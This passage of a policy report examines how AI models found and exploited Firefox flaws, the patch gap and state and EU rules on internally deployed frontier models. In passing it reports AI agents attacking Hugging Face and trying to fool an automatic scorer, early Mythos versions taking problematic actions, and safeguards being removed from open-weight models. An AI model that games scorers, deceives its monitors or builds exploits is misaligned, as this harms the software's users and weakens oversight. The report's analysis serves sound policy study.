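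Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Firefox has layers of protection, so attackers usually need several flaws to take it over, and the 180 serious flaws don't amount to 180 possible break-ins. Some of the older protections also held against the models. Mozilla's logs show many attempts to escape by one route, all stopped by a change its engineers had already made to the browser's design.

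Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, an average of about 200 per partner, according to Fasano and colleagues. A flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and a small volunteer project has far fewer contributors. It is unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws were still open when GLM-5.3 came out, so the total is better evidence of how well Mythos Preview finds flaws than of how much safer people became.

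The open model also helped defenders. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek. Defenders outside Glasswing therefore got some of the same benefit as its members, but later.

### The attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's study

Firefox was still vulnerable in the autumn. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, the fix appears in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can use the fix to learn about a flaw that most people still have. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without human help.

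It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. A real attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who merely visited a hostile web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and was limited to 48 hours. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. No company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work.

The $1,000 is the cost of one additional attack after the setup is complete. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment to run them in. A first-time attacker wouldn't need to repeat all of the researchers' experiments, so they would spend less than that, but probably more than $1,000.

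They also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might work.

Mozilla's repairs in the spring were still useful because they removed old flaws, but the patch gap opens again with every new fix. A project that finds more flaws publishes more fixes, which gives attackers more to study unless it also delivers updates faster. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so months of searching with strong models had missed at least one. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which is still slower than an attack that takes two days.

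Mythos Preview had shown the same skill earlier. Anthropic reported in June that the model had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3's six out of six is not directly comparable, because the two results count different things. An attacker needs only one usable fix in each release. If each fix independently had Mythos Preview's success rate, a release with five fixes would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one usable fix.

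Anthropic found that its public models could also build such attacks with their safeguards turned off, though they built fewer. So the danger in the patch gap didn't begin with Mythos. Both the safeguards and the decision to withhold Mythos kept Anthropic's customers from using its models to build these attacks, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

### Whether attacks rose

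Criminals were interested in open-weight models before GLM-5.3 existed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, though these discussions don't show that anyone carried out an attack.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert looked for such attacks after the release of GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights became available, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considered this a point against banning open-weight models.

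Later that month, so many critical flaws became public that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsiders the danger in response, but suspects that much of the activity was defensive, with more people working to find and repair flaws. Reports of flaws would rise if defenders were using AI well or if attackers were forcing them to hurry, so we can't tell from the number of reports whether attacks rose.

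Thieves also stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. Lambert warns that cryptocurrency companies are a poor indicator because they have always suffered large thefts. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, so they may have started before GLM-5.3's weights were available.

The available evidence therefore shows no clear rise in attacks caused by the open release, but it couldn't easily have shown one. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no record with its developer, and victims may never learn which model their attackers used. Two months is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to publish what they find.

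### The cost of withholding

Anthropic had Mythos internally for 105 days before the public could use it, and 63 of those days resulted from its decision on 7 April to release the model only to partners. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for longer, about six months. But Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a bigger advance than most earlier releases, so its staff had an unusually large advantage over outsiders during the 105 days.

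Withholding the model from the public did not reduce the risk of losing control of it inside the company. Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before wide internal use, while the public waited 15 weeks. It judged the overall risk from misalignment very low, but higher than for earlier models, and disclosed that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions. It also concluded that the model wasn't dramatically speeding up AI research, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

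AI Futures Notes' argument that delay leaves society uninformed applies only partly to this case. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages on the day it announced Glasswing, so governments, rivals and journalists knew the model existed and roughly what it could do. Government bodies and other outside groups had also tested it. But most people had to rely on these accounts. An independent researcher with a new idea about how Mythos Preview might fail couldn't test that idea on the model, and a small software project couldn't check how many of its flaws the model would find.

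A stronger complaint is that a private company chose who could defend themselves first. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this approach and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools. Z.ai had a commercial interest in that argument, and its own two-week delay also favoured selected partners. But defenders do use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

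Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox study supports Papadatos's point about speed, because GLM-5.3 needed at most two days for each attack and even a well-staffed browser maker needs longer to deliver a fix. Delangue's argument is more convincing for an organisation like Hugging Face, which has the staff to start using a new model immediately.

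### Why 2026 can't settle the question

No one knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview immediately. Criminals might have used it for serious attacks in April and May, or its safeguards might have held while thousands more projects repaired their software. Z.ai might also have caught up sooner by training on the model's outputs. No disaster occurred between April and August, which could mean that withholding the model worked or that it was less dangerous than Anthropic feared.

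It is hard to know how much the partners gained from Mythos, because too much else changed at the same time and defenders without it had other help. Researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security company Aisle claimed in June that its own system did better than Mythos in several tests, and OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks.

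Firefox is also an unusually favourable case. Mozilla had a working system and engineers ready to use it before Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla also chose to publish its results. A hospital supplier with ten-year-old software might have fixed almost nothing with the same model.

Researchers could still learn more from the episode by comparing software that Glasswing's partners maintain with similar software that they don't. If early access helped, attackers should have exploited fewer flaws in the partners' software after late August than in the months before. Even that comparison would be biased, because Anthropic chose partners whose software is important, and attackers prefer important targets.

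## Which frontier laws and proposals act on

Which frontier a rule acts on depends on its trigger, the event that starts a duty. A duty that starts when a company trains a model or uses it internally acts on the research frontier, while one that starts at public release, or when users come to harm, acts on the deployment frontier. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview though no law required it to. California's SB 53, the main American law on advanced models then in force, requires plans and reports but doesn't let the state stop a release. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the European Union has stronger powers, and members of Congress want to go further.

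### What triggers each duty

California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts such a training run, and a "large frontier developer" if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk. It must explain how they review that risk before they release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

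Developers have a separate duty to publish a transparency report on each new model by the time they "deploy" it, which means making it "available to a third party". The public therefore gets no such report on a model that stays inside the company.

Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same is true of loss of control. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can count without any injury, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as this kind of deception. It is doubtful that it does, because Greenblatt found that the agents mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer rather than people.

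New York's RAISE Act repeats most of this. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the revised text, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without first filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners. This requirement acts on the research frontier because it applies before anyone uses the model.

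Illinois has the same filing rule and 72-hour deadline. It is also the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Most of the relevant companies follow the Code of Practice to meet their other duties under the AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the code's signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta.

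The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes further than the state laws. Signatories must find a model's risks acceptable before they proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use". They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one was injured. But the detailed Model Report, with its test results and reasons for going ahead, is due only when the model goes on the market.

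All three state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". That incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evading control. The definition covers misuse and loss of control but leaves out harm that accumulates slowly. It covers concentration of power only if that leads to one of these incidents.

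Some EU rules do apply to ordinary use. Chatbots have had to disclose that they are AI since August 2026, but the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher, told Soares that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. If she is right, disclosure will do little to prevent dependence.

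### Rules for a model that stays internal

The table shows what a large developer owes for a model that only its own staff ever use.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duties for an internal model | Duty only on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Framework that covers internal use, regular risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Public transparency report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a filing before development | Public transparency report |
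| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Filing, risk summaries and incident reports within 72 hours, then a framework and yearly audits from 2028 | Public transparency report |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 (the code is voluntary) | Disputed. If the rules apply: notification, risk checks during development and use, incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Full risk assessment and Model Report |

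All of these laws address internal use, but the state laws leave a large gap. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework and send summaries. A company that raised billions from investors, trained a very capable model and sold nothing would have to do neither. It would still have to report critical incidents, but New York and Illinois can fine only large developers for failing to do so. Because revenue usually comes from customers, the threshold partly limits the rules on internal use to companies that sell AI.

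New York's law also applies only to models that somebody develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. If a company trained a model outside New York and only its staff in San Francisco used it, the law would not apply until the company released the model to New Yorkers.

In Europe, it "remains an open question" whether the AI Act covers internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal ones, but its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the rules, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service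 for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could try to use that exception for a model that does research, though the argument is weak if the research produces the company's next product. The Act also exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research.

The code requires a developer to protect a model's weights against theft until it publishes or deletes them, but exempts models that are less capable than some open-weight model. The exemption is sensible for misuse, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. It also means that the duty can end within months, once open-weight models catch up, even if the developer never releases the model.

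New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $300 million if that revenue is $10 billion. The European Commission can also demand access to a model or order a company to withdraw it. Its AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team, so it can investigate only a few companies closely.

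### Three gaps in the rules

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the European, Californian and New York rules with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025. They found three gaps in all four, to varying degrees.

The scope of the California and New York laws is unclear because neither defines "extensively", so a company can decide for itself when trial use has become extensive. The Senate bill would make every developer of an advanced model hand over code and weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which would not affect a company that plans to use its model only in-house.

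Another gap is that the rules assess a model at particular moments, while an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then keeps training and connecting to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, even though each change was too small to count as material under the company's own criteria. Public models change more slowly in this way because customers usually want a stable version.

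Regulators also lack information about internal models. Users and journalists find faults in public models, but outsiders can't see internal ones. Even an official with the power to demand documents must know that a model exists before asking about it. The state laws call for summaries rather than the underlying test data, and California and New York have no independent way to check those summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants.

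The information gap has narrowed a little since Kwon and Casper wrote in January. Illinois auditors will get unredacted documents, but mainly to check whether a company follows its own framework, which could be inadequate. The EU's notification rule requires companies to tell officials about models during development, though it may not cover models a company doesn't intend to sell.

In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single risk report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A company would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would argue in it that this use was safe. It would give most details about threats from insiders to regulators in confidence. Companies would then report when a new danger arose rather than on a fixed date, and one format would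 cost them less than three. But gradual changes to an existing model could still go unnoticed, and regulators would still rely on what companies reported about themselves.

Kwon and Casper discuss using the total computation a model has used while running as a trigger, which companies would find harder to evade. Duties would begin once a model passed a limit, whatever the company called the work. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. A harmless model that sorts millions of documents might pass the limit long before a dangerous one that a few researchers consult.

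### Proposals to slow development

In the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI progress. The letter has no legal force. The best argument for its request is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. In Gan's model, a shared pace made catastrophe much less likely. Competitors might also break antitrust law if they agreed on a limit among themselves, but a government can impose one.

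The SAFE AI Act would give the government such a power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and place official evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators would help with the problem Fudenberg and Koh identified, that a firm can exceed a shared pace without its rivals noticing. The act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

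One objection is that nobody can measure capability well enough to set a speed limit. Anthropic says its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements, so a company could exceed the limit without knowing it, or deny that it had. Foreign developers would not have to obey, and slowing American companies might let them take the lead. The power to set the limit could also be dangerous, because officials who control the pace of every leading company would have great influence over who benefits from AI. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view would add that the law targets the wrong stage, since they expect most harm to depend on how people use AI.

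Another weakness is that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate of the past two years, about eleven models would take first place on Epoch AI's index in that time.

### Proposals to control release and use

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require outside approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would make it harder for the company to launch on schedule despite its testers' doubts. The case for requiring approval is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. The review could also give defenders time to prepare, if they got access to the model during it.

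Approval at release does much less to protect against loss of control inside a company, because the model is already running there. It can also harm defenders by delaying their access. Withholding Mythos Preview delayed access by nine weeks for defenders outside Anthropic's programme, and a slow review would delay every new model in a similar way. Chinese developers, which kept publishing weights during the June 2026 export-control order, would not need American approval to do so. If a review took longer than open-weight models take to catch up, people could download an equally capable model without safeguards before they could buy access to the reviewed model.

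A narrower proposal, made by the Republican chairs of two House committees in November 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. American companies use them because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, so a ban would raise costs. It would also deprive some defenders of a useful tool, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents suggests. A ban could protect government systems from hidden flaws in the models, but it would do less to prevent misuse than to reduce dependence on China, because criminals could still download them.

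Neither these federal proposals nor Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act was law in early December 2026. Like the other two bills, the FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and it would leave stronger state laws in place. Any bill not enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

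### The reward for staying internal

A duty that applies only at public release gives a developer a reason not to release. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the one that sells access must publish a report and perhaps wait for approval, while the one that only uses its model for its own research does not have to do either. Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable systems may stay internal, where oversight is weakest. If so, a rule meant to reduce misuse could make loss of control and concentration of power more likely.

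This incentive is stronger when the duty is more burdensome. A transparency report takes some staff time, but leading developers already publish long system cards, so the added burden is unlikely to outweigh the revenue from a new model. An approval process could be far more burdensome. It could also widen the internal-public gap even if every company still wanted to release. If a company used a model internally for two months before launch and approval took another two, its staff would have the model four months before the public instead of two.

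There is no good evidence that any company has kept a model internal to avoid regulation. Kwon and Casper argue from incentives and give no example. Mythos Preview is a poor example because Anthropic gave it to partners for security work, which probably counts as deployment under SB 53. Anthropic also published a system card the same day. Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, is a slightly better example, but Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily and says it never intended to release it.

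The few known dates don't suggest an effect either. Before any of these laws existed, OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for longer than Anthropic kept Mythos from the public while SB 53 was in force. Two models are far too few for a real comparison, and a company avoiding the rules would be unlikely to admit it. Regulators could look for the effect by recording when each model's internal use begins and checking whether the wait before release grows after a new rule comes into force. None of the state laws explicitly requires developers to report when internal use begins.
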